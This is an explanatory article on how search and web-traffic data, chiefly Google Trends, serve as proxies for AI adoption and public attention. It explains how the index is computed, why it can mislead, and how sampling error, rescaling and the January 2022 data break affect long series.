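# Search and web-traffic data as measures of AI adoption and public response

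## What is being measured and what stands in for it

Search and web-traffic data record what people type into Google, which sites they open and which apps they install. Economists, journalists and forecasters use them to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading and how the public is responding to it. The best-known source is Google Trends, a free tool that reports the popularity of a search on a scale from 0 to 100. All such figures are proxies. Researchers cannot directly observe how a whole population uses AI, so they use related measures that are easier to observe.

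Different measures of AI use can be hard to reconcile. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported more than one billion weekly active users in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). CTV News reported that this count covers all of the company's AI products, including its programming tool Codex. Yet AI tools from all companies made up 1.65 percent of activity in a large panel of American desktop users in the first quarter of 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

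Both figures could be correct, because they measure different things. One is a count of accounts worldwide in a week, and the other is a share of people's activity on one type of device in one country. Judging how much of the gap this difference explains requires evidence about phones, panels and company records. It also requires a definition of "using AI", since the phrase covers several quantities that may not rise and fall together.

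### Adoption, intensity, depth, attention, sentiment

Adoption is the share of people, households or firms that use AI at least once in a stated period. The length of that period affects the count. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, counts anyone who used a generative AI tool in the past three months. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI policy observatory, OECD.AI, uses average monthly visitors instead. Someone who opens a chatbot once a quarter counts as one user in Eurostat's figure but adds only about a third of a user to OECD.AI's average.

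Published adoption rates for the same country can therefore differ widely. A national survey found that 62 percent of American adults under 65 used AI in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives 31.3 percent of working-age Americans for the first quarter of that year. The survey relies on people's own answers, while Microsoft estimates its figure from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. Microsoft multiplies the share of its users who visit AI sites by the share of the population with a desktop device, then scales the result up to account for phones, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion* by Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025). The method excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month, because such light users would lower the rate.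 Both figures are called adoption rates, but a forecaster who combines them into one series will see a sharp rise or fall that did not happen.

Intensity of use is how much users use AI, measured in messages, hours or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people on individual plans sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The message count is informative, but the task count is cumulative, so it cannot fall. OECD.AI uses visit length as a proxy for intensity, and found that the average visit rose from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 in early 2026. That could mean more use, but visits also lengthen when the model takes longer to answer.

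Depth of use at work is how much of a job involves AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but AI assisted only 6.3 percent of work hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Equitable Growth reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but that fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by over half of the people who do them. So a single survey, without any desktop panel data, can show both a large share of people using AI and a small share of activity involving it.

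Attention is how much people look at or look up a subject, and sentiment is whether they feel favourable, worried or hostile towards it. A student who wants help with an essay and a translator afraid of losing work may both search Google for "AI", and the search count does not show how their feelings differ.

Some researchers conflate these targets. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a statistical model of how the public reacts to AI innovation, measures "public response" with Google searches for 20 AI-related terms. The paper itself describes the resulting index as behaving like a measure of salience, or attention. The index cannot distinguish approval from opposition. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring federal civil cases without a lawyer, treats searches for "AI" and ChatGPT's weekly users as signs of one "public-adoption and attention trend" because the two series have a rank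 correlation of 0.991. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the quarters from lowest to highest, so any two series that rise nearly every quarter will have one close to 1, whether or not they are related.

Searches for a chatbot can fall even as more people use it. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 residents use a chatbot in the first year, and most reach it by typing its name into Google. By the second year the number of users has doubled, but most have the app on their phones and seldom search for it.

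| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 | doubles |
| Searches per user each month | 3 | 1 | falls by two thirds |
| Total searches | 3,000 | 2,000 | falls by a third |
| Messages per user each month | 20 | 30 | rises by half |
| Total messages | 20,000 | 60,000 | triples |
| Residents worried about AI | 40% | 55% | rises by 15 points |

Total searches are users multiplied by searches per user, so if the number of users doubles and each searches a third as often, search volume falls to two thirds of its original level. An analyst with only the search data would report that interest in the chatbot had faded, even though use tripled and worry grew that year. Search data can also overstate adoption, since a scandal at the company might double searches without adding a user.

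*From Search to GenAI Queries* (Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein, 2026) tracked Google searches for physics concepts such as kinetic energy in more than 20 countries over three academic years, starting in August 2022, and checked the results against Wikipedia page views in seven languages. Both searches and page views fell for most topics, and the paper uses this decline as a proxy for students turning away from search as AI tools spread. This is plausible, but the data don't show where the students went. Searches also held steady or fell only moderately in English-speaking regions, although Misra and colleagues rank North America first among world regions in AI use, so the size of the drop cannot be a simple measure of how many people have adopted AI.

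### The acts behind the numbers

Every proxy begins with somebody doing something, and it is worth asking what and who before asking what the number means.

| Proxy | Act it records | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trends | Typing a query, counted as a share of all queries | People who search with Google |
| Keyword-volume tools | Typing a given phrase, as an estimated monthly count | Search-engine users, mostly Google's |
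| Site-visit estimates | Opening a website | Web visitors, but not people who use only the app |
| Browsing panels | Opening any page on a monitored device | People whose devices carry tracking software |
| App downloads | Installing an app | Owners of phones and tablets |
| Wikipedia page views | Opening an encyclopedia article | Readers, and some automated programs |
| Social posts | Publishing a message | The users who post, and automated accounts |

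Of these acts, opening a chatbot's website comes closest to sending it a message, which is why economists have relied on site visits. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank paper by Liu, Huang and Wang, tracked the 60 most-visited consumer AI tools with estimates from Semrush, a marketing-data firm. OECD.AI uses estimates from Similarweb, a competitor of Semrush, and divides the monthly visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by each country's population. Similarweb combines data from a panel of millions of internet users with figures that partner websites share and public information, so site-visit estimates and browsing panels overlap more than the table suggests. The OECD.AI measure leaves out phone apps and AI built into other software.

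*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses home-computer browsing data from the measurement firm Comscore and counts a household as an adopter once it has ever visited ChatGPT. Because the data cover only home computers, a household that moved to the phone app would otherwise appear to have quit. But this means the measure can never fall, so a household that tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and lost interest counts the same as one that uses it every day.

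App figures, conversely, miss people who use a service only through its website. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had one billion monthly app users in May 2026, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* points out that this number covers only the app. Downloads are a weaker sign of adoption than active users, since people install many apps they never open again. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days of its debut in January 2025. That chart position is good evidence of a burst of curiosity but little evidence of how many people were still using DeepSeek in the spring.

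### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track. Suppose an analyst downloads the Google Trends series for "AI" on Monday and again on Tuesday, for the same country and dates. If the two files disagree, the problem is reliability, and averaging more downloads can fix it. If they agree perfectly, but most people who typed "AI" wanted news about share prices, the series is reliable but still a poor measure of chatbot use, and averaging more downloads won't help.

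*The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* (Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, 2025) reviewed 360 studies published up to the end of 2021. Only 35 percent tested in any way whether their search terms measured what they were meant to measure, and 7 percent drew more than one sample to see whether the numbers stayed the same. Four of the 360 studies dealt with every problem on the reviewers' list, which also includes generalizability, or whether a result about Google's users holds for everyone else.

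The reviewers sort the studies by what they set out to measure, in line with the distinctions above. About 60 percent used searches to measure public interest, 22 percent attitudes and 24 percent behaviour, with some overlap. Measuring attitudes or behaviour requires much more from the data. Hölzl and colleagues argue that searches can measure an attitude only if changes in volume come from people who search because they hold that attitude. This condition often looks doubtful, because attitudes tend to be fairly stable while search volume jumps in response to news stories.

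A check can also use too little data to be informative. *Coupled-NeuralHP* compares its search index with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about AI, and finds a correlation of 0.57, but it uses only three points in time. With three points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

OECD.AI publishes charts of AI searches by country, and its methodological note, *Google Trends Data*, states that the data "measures public interest in a topic". This claim is testable. It is valid only if Google's users resemble the public, people search for what interests them, and the words they type refer to the topic. The note gives some reason for care about the last condition, because OECD.AI had to remove searches for Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program whose users also shorten its name to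 "AI". The note also warns that one of the charts can't be used to compare countries, because Google scales each country's series to its own peak.

There is decent evidence that the OECD.AI claim can hold. Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, proposed testing search data against existing measures of what the public cares about. He used a Gallup poll question on the most important problem facing the country, and found that carefully chosen search terms followed the answers for immigration, terrorism and the economy. Many terms that had looked just as reasonable did not. The claim is best read as a hypothesis to test again for each search term. Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns only attention, so adoption and sentiment would need their own tests.

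### Why forecasters want the data anyway

The alternatives are slow, expensive or recent. The American survey behind the 62 percent figure began tracking AI in August 2024 and reports quarterly, so it has no data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Misra and colleagues note that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States. Google Trends is free, covers most of the world, updates in near real time and goes back to 2004. Moon and Barlev (2026) add in *Google search data for psychological scientists* that researchers can still get a baseline after an unexpected event by looking up what people searched for the week before. People may also search for things they would not tell a pollster.

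Forecasters use the data in three ways, and each requires different things of a proxy. One is what economists call nowcasting, which means estimating the present before official figures are available. A well-known early example was Google Flu Trends, which used 45 search queries to estimate the spread of influenza ahead of reports from American health authorities. The OECD.AI chatbot series is also a nowcast. A nowcast needs a stable link between the proxy and the target, and chatbot use is so new that there has been little time to establish one.

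Search data can forecast behavior only if people search before they act. Migration researchers have used searches for "visa" or "immigration" to forecast how many people will move abroad, on the assumption that people look up the rules before they move. It is less clear what people would search for before they start using AI. Trying a chatbot takes a minute, so the search and the first use may happen on the same day.

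The remaining use is settling forecasting questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people put probabilities on events, and each question needs a source to settle it. Metaculus' *What will Google Trends search interest for Donald Trump be* (2021) asked for the July 2024 level as a percentage of the level in November 2016, when Trump won the presidency. The forecasters' median was about 46 percent, and the result was above 50 percent, the top of the question's range. A gunman wounded Trump at a rally that month, and people search for a candidate after an event like that whatever they think of him.

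Metaculus' *Will the total interest in Effective Altruism on Google Trends in 2030* (2018) asks whether searches for that philanthropic movement will reach at least a fifth of their 2017 total. Validity hardly matters for a question like this, since the index is itself the thing being forecast, but reliability matters a great deal. Google changed how it collects Trends data in January 2022, between the two years being compared, and has not explained how the change affected the numbers.

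## How a Google Trends number is computed

Google Trends first calculates the share of Google searches in a given place and period that match a term. It then scores that share relative to the highest share in the same request. The score can therefore change because people searched for the term more or less, because they searched for other things more or less, or because the analyst requested different dates.

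Google describes most of the procedure on a help page. It has five steps:

1. Google draws a sample of searches, since the full record would be too large to process quickly.
2. It counts the sampled searches that match the term.
3. It divides that count by all sampled searches for the same place and period.
4. It scales the results so that the highest point in the request is 100.
5. It rounds each score to a whole number, and shows 0 where very few people searched for the term.

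Before rounding, the formula is:

index at t = 100 × (k_t / n_t) / max over s of (k_s / n_s)

Here t is one period, such as a week, k_t is the number of sampled searches in that period that match the term, and n_t is the number of all sampled searches in that period. The index s covers every period in the request, so the last part of the formula is the term's highest share in any period. If the request compares several terms, Google scales them all to the highest share that any of them reached.

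Researchers often call the result relative search volume, as in *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks* (2026), which used it to control for changes in outside interest in TED. Nobody can calculate the number of searches from it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Trends*, points out that a term with 200 searches a week and one with two million can both score 100. Google's maps use the same formula to compare regions instead of periods, so a small region can score 100 while a large one with far more searches scores 60.

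Because Google works from a sample, k_t / n_t is a noisy approximation of K_t / N_t, the same share in the full record, which outsiders cannot see (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025, *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*). Google draws a new sample at midnight UTC, so an identical request can return slightly different scores the next day. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy.

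Google Trends excludes some searches. Google removes repeated searches by the same person over a short time, so someone who opens ChatGPT by typing its name into Google ten times in an hour may count once. This removes some information about how heavily people use a product. Google also drops queries that contain apostrophes and searches that its own AI products run automatically. Those products include AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary results. Google's help page listed the exclusion of automatic searches in its July 2026 version but not in its September 2025 version. It is unclear whether Google changed the data or only the description.

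### Terms, topics and categories

The count k_t depends on which searches qualify as a match. A search term matches searches that contain its words, so "banana" also matches "banana sandwich", an example from Google's *Compare Trends search terms*. Two words match in any order, even with other words between them, unless the analyst puts them in quotation marks. A plus sign adds alternatives, and a minus sign excludes searches that contain a given word.

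A term does not cover misspellings, spelling variants, synonyms or plurals, so "chatgpt" misses searches for "chat gpt" unless the analyst adds that spelling. Terms are also tied to a language. Google notes that the Japanese word for "cat" returns little data for the United States. Similarly, the English phrase "artificial intelligence" misses searches in other languages, so a world map of that phrase partly shows where people search in English.

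A topic is Google's grouping of searches about one concept across languages and spellings, so the topic London includes searches for "Londres". Rogers (2021), in *15 tips for getting the most out of Google Trends*, advises choosing topics where possible. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, a lesson for journalists, adds that users should compare topics only with other topics. A topic can be much broader than a term with the same name, so a chart that mixes the two may show a gap caused by the matching rules.

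Google does not publish which searches it assigns to a topic, and some assignments look wrong. Moon and Barlev found that the topic Weather seemed to leave out the usual Spanish words for weather. Scores were missing for every Spanish-speaking country except Spain. They also found a spike in the topic Lion, meaning the animal, on 21 July 2011, the day after Apple released a Mac operating system called Lion. An earlier study had ranked lions as the most popular of 100 animals, but when Moon and Barlev used only dates before Apple's release, tigers came first.

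A topic is still probably a better starting point than an English term for comparing countries, because an English term is certain to miss searches in other languages, while a topic only might. Google lists the queries most closely related to each topic, and an analyst can check that list in each country's language.

Users can also narrow a match by choosing one of about 1,200 nested categories. Moon and Barlev tried "bush" in the United States and got a mostly seasonal pattern, which suggests that people were searching for shrubs. In the Politics category, they got one large spike in November 2020, possibly because former president George W. Bush congratulated Joe Biden on winning the election. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Trends Explore Page Adds Filter By Category*, reports that Google brought the filters to its redesigned Explore page in September 2026, where they work with or without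 a search term. A category might help to separate artificial intelligence from Adobe Illustrator, the confusion that OECD.AI had to correct. But Google doesn't explain how it sorts searches into categories either, so the filter needs the same checking as a topic.

### Why the index can fall while searches rise

The denominator, n_t, causes one of the most common misreadings, which is to take a fall in a term's share of searches as a fall in the number of searches for it. Suppose Google handles 100 million searches in a country in one month, and 1.0 million of them match a term. A few years later it handles 150 million in a month, and 1.2 million match. Searches for the term have risen by 20%, but their share of all searches has fallen from 1.0% to 0.8%.

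| | Earlier month | Later month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching searches | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | up 20% |
| All searches | 100 million | 150 million | up 50% |
| Share | 1.0% | 0.8% | down 20% |
| Index | 100 | 80 | down 20 points |

To keep its score of 100, the term would have needed 1.5 million searches. The line on the chart can therefore fall even when more people search for the term. *Google Trends*, another Google News Initiative lesson, explains that a falling line means a drop in the term's relative popularity, not necessarily in its number of searches.

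Google's total number of queries is growing, which lowers the Trends number of any term whose searches grow more slowly. The effect is negligible over a few weeks, but it builds up over the years that AI adoption forecasts usually cover. If total searches grew by 10 percent a year, a term with a steady number of searches would fall from 100 to 62 in five years.

Queries are also getting longer, which can have the opposite effect. A term matches any query that contains it, so "email" matches both the single word and a request for help with writing a polite email to a landlord. Each query adds one to the denominator regardless of length, but a longer query can match more terms. Common words can therefore gain index points because people have started to type full sentences. An analyst with only the index cannot tell how far the two effects cancel out.

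A Google Trends number also depends on who is searching. In many countries, searches related to science seem to have declined over the past 20 years. Moon and Barlev cite earlier researchers' explanation that the first Google users were unusually interested in science and technology, and that later users enlarged the denominator by searching for other things. Something similar could happen to AI terms in countries where internet access is still spreading.

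### How the request changes the score

The other half of the formula, the maximum, depends on the time range and terms the analyst chooses. Google's lesson for journalists uses the topic Veganism as an example. A chart of 2017 reaches 100 on a different date from a chart of the past five years. Adding ketogenic diet as a comparison moves the peaks again.

The table below uses invented search figures for a chatbot's name. The first request covers January to June, the second extends to December, and the third covers the full year and adds a very popular term that peaks at 5,000 of every 100,000 searches.

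| Month | Matches per 100,000 searches | January–June | January–December | With popular term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 50 | 20 | <1 |
| March | 40 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| May | 30 | 75 | 30 | 1 |
| November | 100 | – | 100 | 2 |

March's score is 100, 40 or 1 depending on the dates requested, although the searches made in March are the same. Articles written in July and December could truthfully report March's score as 100 and 40 respectively, so neither figure means much unless the article also gives the dates of the request.

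Adding the popular term, as in the last column, is worse than extending the dates, which shrank the scores but kept their proportions, because it loses information. March and May now have the same score, even though March had a third more searches per 100,000. Moon and Barlev give a similar warning about small scores. A 1 and a 2 could stand for 0.6 and 2.4, a fourfold difference, or for 1.4 and 1.6, which are nearly the same.

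In *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, West (2020) requested data for Munich and four smaller Bavarian towns together. The series for Arnstorf, the least popular, was 0 in every week of 2019. The resort of Rottach-Egern seemed to attract interest in only one week of the summer, but more precise measurement showed that its popularity had grown gradually over the season.

A zero can also be a missing value. According to Moon and Barlev, the website shows "<1" when a term's share is tiny compared with the peak, and shows 0 only when the number of searches fell below a privacy threshold that Google does not disclose. Analysts often convert "<1" to 0 so that software can read the file, as Moon and Barlev do in one of their own examples, but then nobody can tell the two apart in the converted data.

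The redesigned Explore page may make flattening more common. It uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to propose and chart up to eight search terms for a subject. If one term is far more popular than the rest, the others will sit near the bottom of the chart. An analyst can see the shape of a small series by requesting it alone.

### Days, weeks and the past few hours

The length of the period requested also determines how detailed the data are. Moon and Barlev report that the website gives daily scores for periods of up to 270 days, weekly scores for up to five years and monthly scores for anything longer. A single request made in December 2026 can still return weekly scores starting almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

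The same event can look much larger on a daily chart than on a weekly one. Suppose a term normally accounts for 10 of every 100,000 searches, but for 80 on the day a new model comes out. On a daily chart, that day is eight times as high as the others. If total searches are the same every day, the week's average is 20, so a weekly chart shows only a doubling.

The latest point on a weekly chart may cover only part of a week. Google's weeks start on Sunday, as Djorno and colleagues note, so data downloaded on a Wednesday cover at most four days of the current week. Because people search for office software mainly on working days, a point that covers only Sunday and Monday could understate interest in an AI tool used at work.

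Google Trends returns scores by the minute for the past four hours, every eight minutes for the past day, and hourly for the past week. Moon and Barlev add that Google does not keep these scores, so an analyst studying the first hours after an AI announcement has to download them within the week. A request made a month later for the same seven days returns only daily scores.

Rogers describes the recent and historical data as two separate datasets, one covering the past week and the other running from 2004 to three days ago. Google's help page also described two samples in September 2025, but the passage was no longer there by July 2026. Joining an hourly series to a daily one as a single measurement would be unwise, because they may come from different samples and each is scaled to its own peak.

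Charts of 30 days or longer use UTC, while charts of seven days or less use the local time of the analyst's browser. If a company in San Francisco releases a model at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the first reactions appear under Wednesday on a three-month chart. On an hourly chart opened in Paris, Californians' late-night searches appear in the middle of the morning. Either shift could distort a comparison of the day before an announcement with the day after.

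### Joining several downloads

An analyst who wants daily scores for several years has to download several files and join them. Each file has its own scale, so the files must overlap. Suppose one file runs from January to August and the next from August to March. If August averages 50 in the first file and 20 in the second, the analyst multiplies every score in the first by 20/50, or 0.4, to put both files on the same scale. A June day that scored 80 becomes 32.

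Moon and Barlev joined three five-year files of weekly searches for the topic Depression in Egypt, covering 2011 to 2023. Each file shared a year with the next. They multiplied the scores in the first file by about 0.56 to put them on the same scale as the other two, which already matched because both contained the same peak week. One shared week would have been enough to find the factor if the scores weren't rounded. Because they are, Moon and Barlev used the whole shared year and gave more weight to weeks with high scores, where rounding matters less.

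An error in the overlap affects every score rescaled with it. If chance variation in the sample raises August to 22 in the second file, the factor becomes 0.44 and every rescaled score from the first file is 10 percent too high. The June day becomes 35 instead of 32. Joining a third file means rescaling the first two together, so the error remains. Another 10 percent error in the same direction would leave the oldest scores 21 percent too high. The combined error would look like a decline in interest over time, and collecting more days within each file would not reveal it.

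Long series can involve many joins. If an analyst builds six years of daily scores from 250-day files, each overlapping the next by 45 days, every new file adds 205 days and the series needs about ten joins. If each join had an independent error of around 2 percent, the scales at the two ends of the series would typically differ by about 6 percent. If all ten errors were in the same direction, the difference would be 22 percent.

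A much wider overlap makes each join more accurate but takes more work. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends in Understanding and Predicting* (2020) used 974 downloads per search term to cover just two years. Each download started one day later than the one before, so neighbouring downloads shared 243 of their 244 days, and every date had 244 scores to average. The scale of the last download still depended on a chain of 973 factors.

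Chaining can also link terms whose popularity is too different for one chart. West's method, Google Trends Anchor Bank, starts with a list of reference terms ranked from obscure to very popular, each close enough in popularity to its neighbours for a fair comparison. It then finds the reference term closest in popularity to a new term, which takes about two requests on average. On this scale, Munich was about 2 percent as popular as "facebook", and Arnstorf about 0.003 percent.

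West also calculated how rounding errors multiply along the ladder. A score of 10 could stand for anything from 9.5 to 10.5, so a comparison with a term that scores 100 may be off by up to 5 percent in either direction. Three such steps connect terms that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.86 to 1.16 thousandths. That margin is wide for a forecast that depends on a few index points, but a direct comparison would have given no estimate. The range covers only rounding error, and sampling error adds to it.

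### The Trends API

In July 2025 Google announced an alpha, or early test version, of a Trends application programming interface (API), which lets computer programs request data directly (Google, 2025). Its main advantage is that scores keep the same scale from one request to the next, so analysts can add new months or compare dozens of terms without chaining. The data cover 1,800 days, ending two days before the request, and are available by day, week, month or year.

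A sample API response in Search Engine Journal's *Google Trends API (Alpha) Launching* (2025) lists search interest of 4,400 and 7,100 for two weeks in January 2024, next to website-style scores of 62 and 100. A later, higher peak would lower both website-style scores but would not change the 4,400 and 7,100. Search Engine Journal called the API's figures "akin to Search Volume", but Google says in its announcement that they are not absolute numbers, so 4,400 does not mean 4,400 searches.

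Few people can use the API. Google planned to admit its first testers around mid-September 2025 and to start "very small", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications*. In August 2026 Google was still taking applications for the alpha and said it could not yet open the API to everyone. Rijo, citing the data vendor Scrapfly, reported in September 2026 that Google had published no price or general release date. Most analysts therefore still depend on the website, and readers without access cannot rerun an analysis that uses the API.

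The API fixes the rescaling problem and should also reduce flattening, because a popular comparison term no longer compresses the other terms' scores into a few whole numbers. Google's announcement doesn't describe a fix for sampling error. If the API's figures are still shares of all searches, as the phrase "search interest" implies, the score in the earlier example would still fall by a fifth even though searches for the term grew by a fifth. A consistent scale also doesn't show whether someone who typed "AI" wanted a chatbot or a share price.

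The window is also too short to settle the Metaculus question that compares searches for effective altruism in 2030 with those in 2017. For AI, a request made in early December 2026 reaches back to about the start of 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's release. By November 2027 those months will have dropped out of the window, and only analysts who saved the data will be able to compare searches before and after the release on the API's scale.

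## What repeated downloads and audits show about reliability

Because Google Trends draws a new sample each day, researchers can measure its reliability by repeating identical requests over days or weeks. Charts of popular terms in large countries barely change, but charts of rare terms, small places or short periods can change so much that one download shows interest rising and another shows it falling.

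### How large the sampling error is

The error depends mainly on how many matching searches the sample contains. Suppose the sample for one week contains a million searches, and one in 1,000 Google searches matches a term. The sample will contain about 1,000 matches, and that number will typically vary by about 32, or 3 percent, due to chance. If only one search in 100,000 matches, the sample will contain about 10 matches, and the typical variation will be about 3, or 32 percent.

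Both results follow from the rule that the typical error of a random count is about the square root of the count. If k is the expected number of matches in the sample, then:

relative error ≈ 1 / √k

| True share of searches | Expected matches in a million | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 32% |

Halving the error takes four times as many matches.

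Scaling each chart to its own peak makes the problem look worse. Suppose interest in the rare term stays the same for a year, with an average of about 10 matches a week. By chance, the highest of the 52 weeks would have around 18 matches and the lowest around 4. The highest week would score 100, so the chart would run from about 22 to 100, and an analyst could easily read the variation as surges and slumps in interest. If interest in the popular term were just as steady, its chart would run only from about 87 to 100.

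Google does not publish the size of its sample or any margin of error. Hölzl and colleagues emailed the company to ask how it draws the sample and got no reply. *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy*, an Australian fact-check (Silk, 2025), puts the sample at about 10 percent of all searches but gives no source. Without the true sample size, the practical way to find the error in a series is to download it again.

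### What happens when researchers repeat a request

For *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues repeated identical Google Trends requests for several weeks in 2020. The requests covered three German words over 16 periods, from single days to just over ten years. "Sofa" had about 200,000 searches a month and "dachdecker" (roofer) about 40,000. "Kurzarbeit", a scheme that puts employees on shorter hours, had few searches until the pandemic made it widely known. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores for the same date, as a percentage of their mean.

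| Type of score | Length of period | "sofa" | "dachdecker" | "kurzarbeit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | One day | 87% | 33% | 38% |
| Daily | One to four months | 6% | 13% | 34% |
| Weekly | 16 months | 2% | 5% | 75% |
| Monthly | Five or ten years | 2% | 2% | 101% |

For "dachdecker", the error shrank by a factor of 2.8 from daily to weekly scores. The square-root rule predicts a close figure, about 2.6, because a week has seven times as many searches as a day.

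"Kurzarbeit" seems to be an exception to the rule, since its scores get less stable over longer periods. The cause is the huge peak in spring 2020, which pushed the scores for earlier dates close to zero. At that level, a change of one point between downloads, from 0 to 1 or back, is enormous in percentage terms. The peak is easy to see in any download, but the level of interest before it is hard to measure. The same would be true of an AI product that was obscure until the week it became famous.

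The hourly results are harder to reconcile with what Google told Behnen and colleagues, which was that differences should be marginal and affect only terms with few searches. "Sofa" was the most popular of the three words but had the least stable hourly scores, and for several days in April 2020 most requests for it returned no data at all. The hourly chart for "kurzarbeit" on 15 April sloped up or down depending on when the researchers requested it. They calculated that search volume left between half and almost three quarters of the differences unexplained, and warned that inconsistencies are particularly large for periods of eight months or less.

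In the same study, up to 35 percent of pairs of downloads failed a statistical test of whether they came from the same distribution. The worst case was the weekly series for "dachdecker", whose individual scores typically varied by only 5 percent. The failures are probably less alarming than they sound. A likely reason is that scores are scaled to the peak week, so if chance makes that week 5 percent too high, every other score in the download comes out about 5 percent too low. The test can detect that shift even though the shape of the chart hasn't changed.

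Small places cause the same problem as rare terms. Between 8 and 27 December 2020, a researcher requested data for "coronavirus + covid" every day and compared the scores of countries, Italian regions and cities. In one set of 13 downloads, Perugia was missing seven times and scored 98 or 100 the other six. Taranto appeared once, with a score of 100. A journalist who checked that day could have reported that no Italian city was more interested in the virus. In this test, only the scores for whole countries were steady enough to use.

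Moon and Barlev found a simple warning sign for this kind of instability. On six days, they downloaded data for a rare search, "I'm sad", and the much broader topic Sadness, for the United States and each state. They measured agreement between days on a scale where 1 means the downloads match perfectly and values near 0 mean they have almost nothing in common.

| Share of zeros in the series | Average agreement |
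|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Up to 10% | 0.73 |
| More than 50% | 0.06 |

The least reliable series without zeros had a reliability of 0.82. A series that is mostly zeros is close to useless, because the dates that get a zero change from one day's download to the next.

Differences in search volume also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether Google Trends is reliable. Cebrián and Domenech report in *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data* that one team downloaded "jobs" 24 times and found correlations of at least 0.99 between downloads. Six downloads of searches related to Austrian cities had correlations between 0.79 and 0.94. Like "jobs", "ChatGPT" in the United States is a high-volume search, so a forecaster can usually rely on one download of its weekly scores.

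### Why averaging helps only partly

The usual remedy for sampling error is to download the series on several days and average the results. If the samples are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of downloads. For the rare term, four downloads would cut the 32 percent error to 16 percent, and 20 would cut it to 7 percent. Matching the popular term's 3 percent error from a single download would take about 100 downloads.

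Cebrián and Domenech tested averaging repeated downloads on artificial data whose true values they knew. They invented a term whose popularity rose over 60 periods with a regular seasonal wave, drew random samples from it and scaled each one as Google does. The term averaged 200 matches per period in one version and 20 in the other. After ten downloads, the average for the popular version correlated at 0.997 with the true series. The rare version was still less accurate after 20 downloads than the popular one was after ten.

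Averaging also changes the scale. In a single download the rare term's scores ran from 18 to 100, but in the average of 20 downloads they ran from about 27 to 81. The peak falls in different periods in different downloads by chance, so no period averages 100. A forecaster who has averaged a year of past data therefore can't just add this week's score from a single new download to that series. A new score of 90 might look like a record only because it is on a different scale.

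Averaging also takes time. With one new sample a day, collecting 20 samples takes about 20 days, though some researchers use tricks to force a new sample sooner. A three-week delay hardly matters for a study of last year's searches, but it is too long for someone tracking reactions to this morning's AI news. Djorno and colleagues make the same point about real-time forecasting. Averaging also can't remove an error that every download shares, such as a change in how Google collects the data.

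### The break of January 2022

On 18 July 2022, Google switched Google Health Trends, a service related to Google Trends that gives approved researchers data through a programming interface, to what it called a "more comprehensive sample of search requests". It applied the new sample to all data from 1 January 2022 onwards. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, measured the effect of the change. He had downloaded weekly data on 421 topics in 30 countries and territories in June for another project, and he downloaded the same weeks again four days after the switch.

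The median correlation between the two downloads was about 0.96 in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, but only 0.26 in 2022. The shorter period may explain part of that drop. The 2022 data covered only 21 weeks, so it lacked a full cycle of seasons, and two noisy series correlate less when the underlying interest varies little. But the shorter period is unlikely to explain why the unusual gaps between the downloads were concentrated in 2022, which made up 12 percent of the data and contained 79 percent of the gaps. In about three quarters of those gaps, the new figure was higher than the old one.

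The public Google Trends website probably has a similar break, since its charts carry a note about a change in data collection from the same date. Myburgh had only one download from before the switch and did not test the public site, so his figures can't serve as a correction factor.

The January 2022 break complicates research on AI because it comes eleven months before ChatGPT's release. If the new sample raised the scores for "machine learning" by 10 percent while real interest stayed the same, a comparison of 2021 with 2023 would show a 10 percent rise, which an analyst might attribute to ChatGPT. Starting the comparison in January 2022 avoids the break but leaves a baseline of only eleven months, which is too short to show how searches usually change over a full year, such as when students go on holiday. The break matters much less for the word "ChatGPT", which hardly anyone could have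 searched for before the release.

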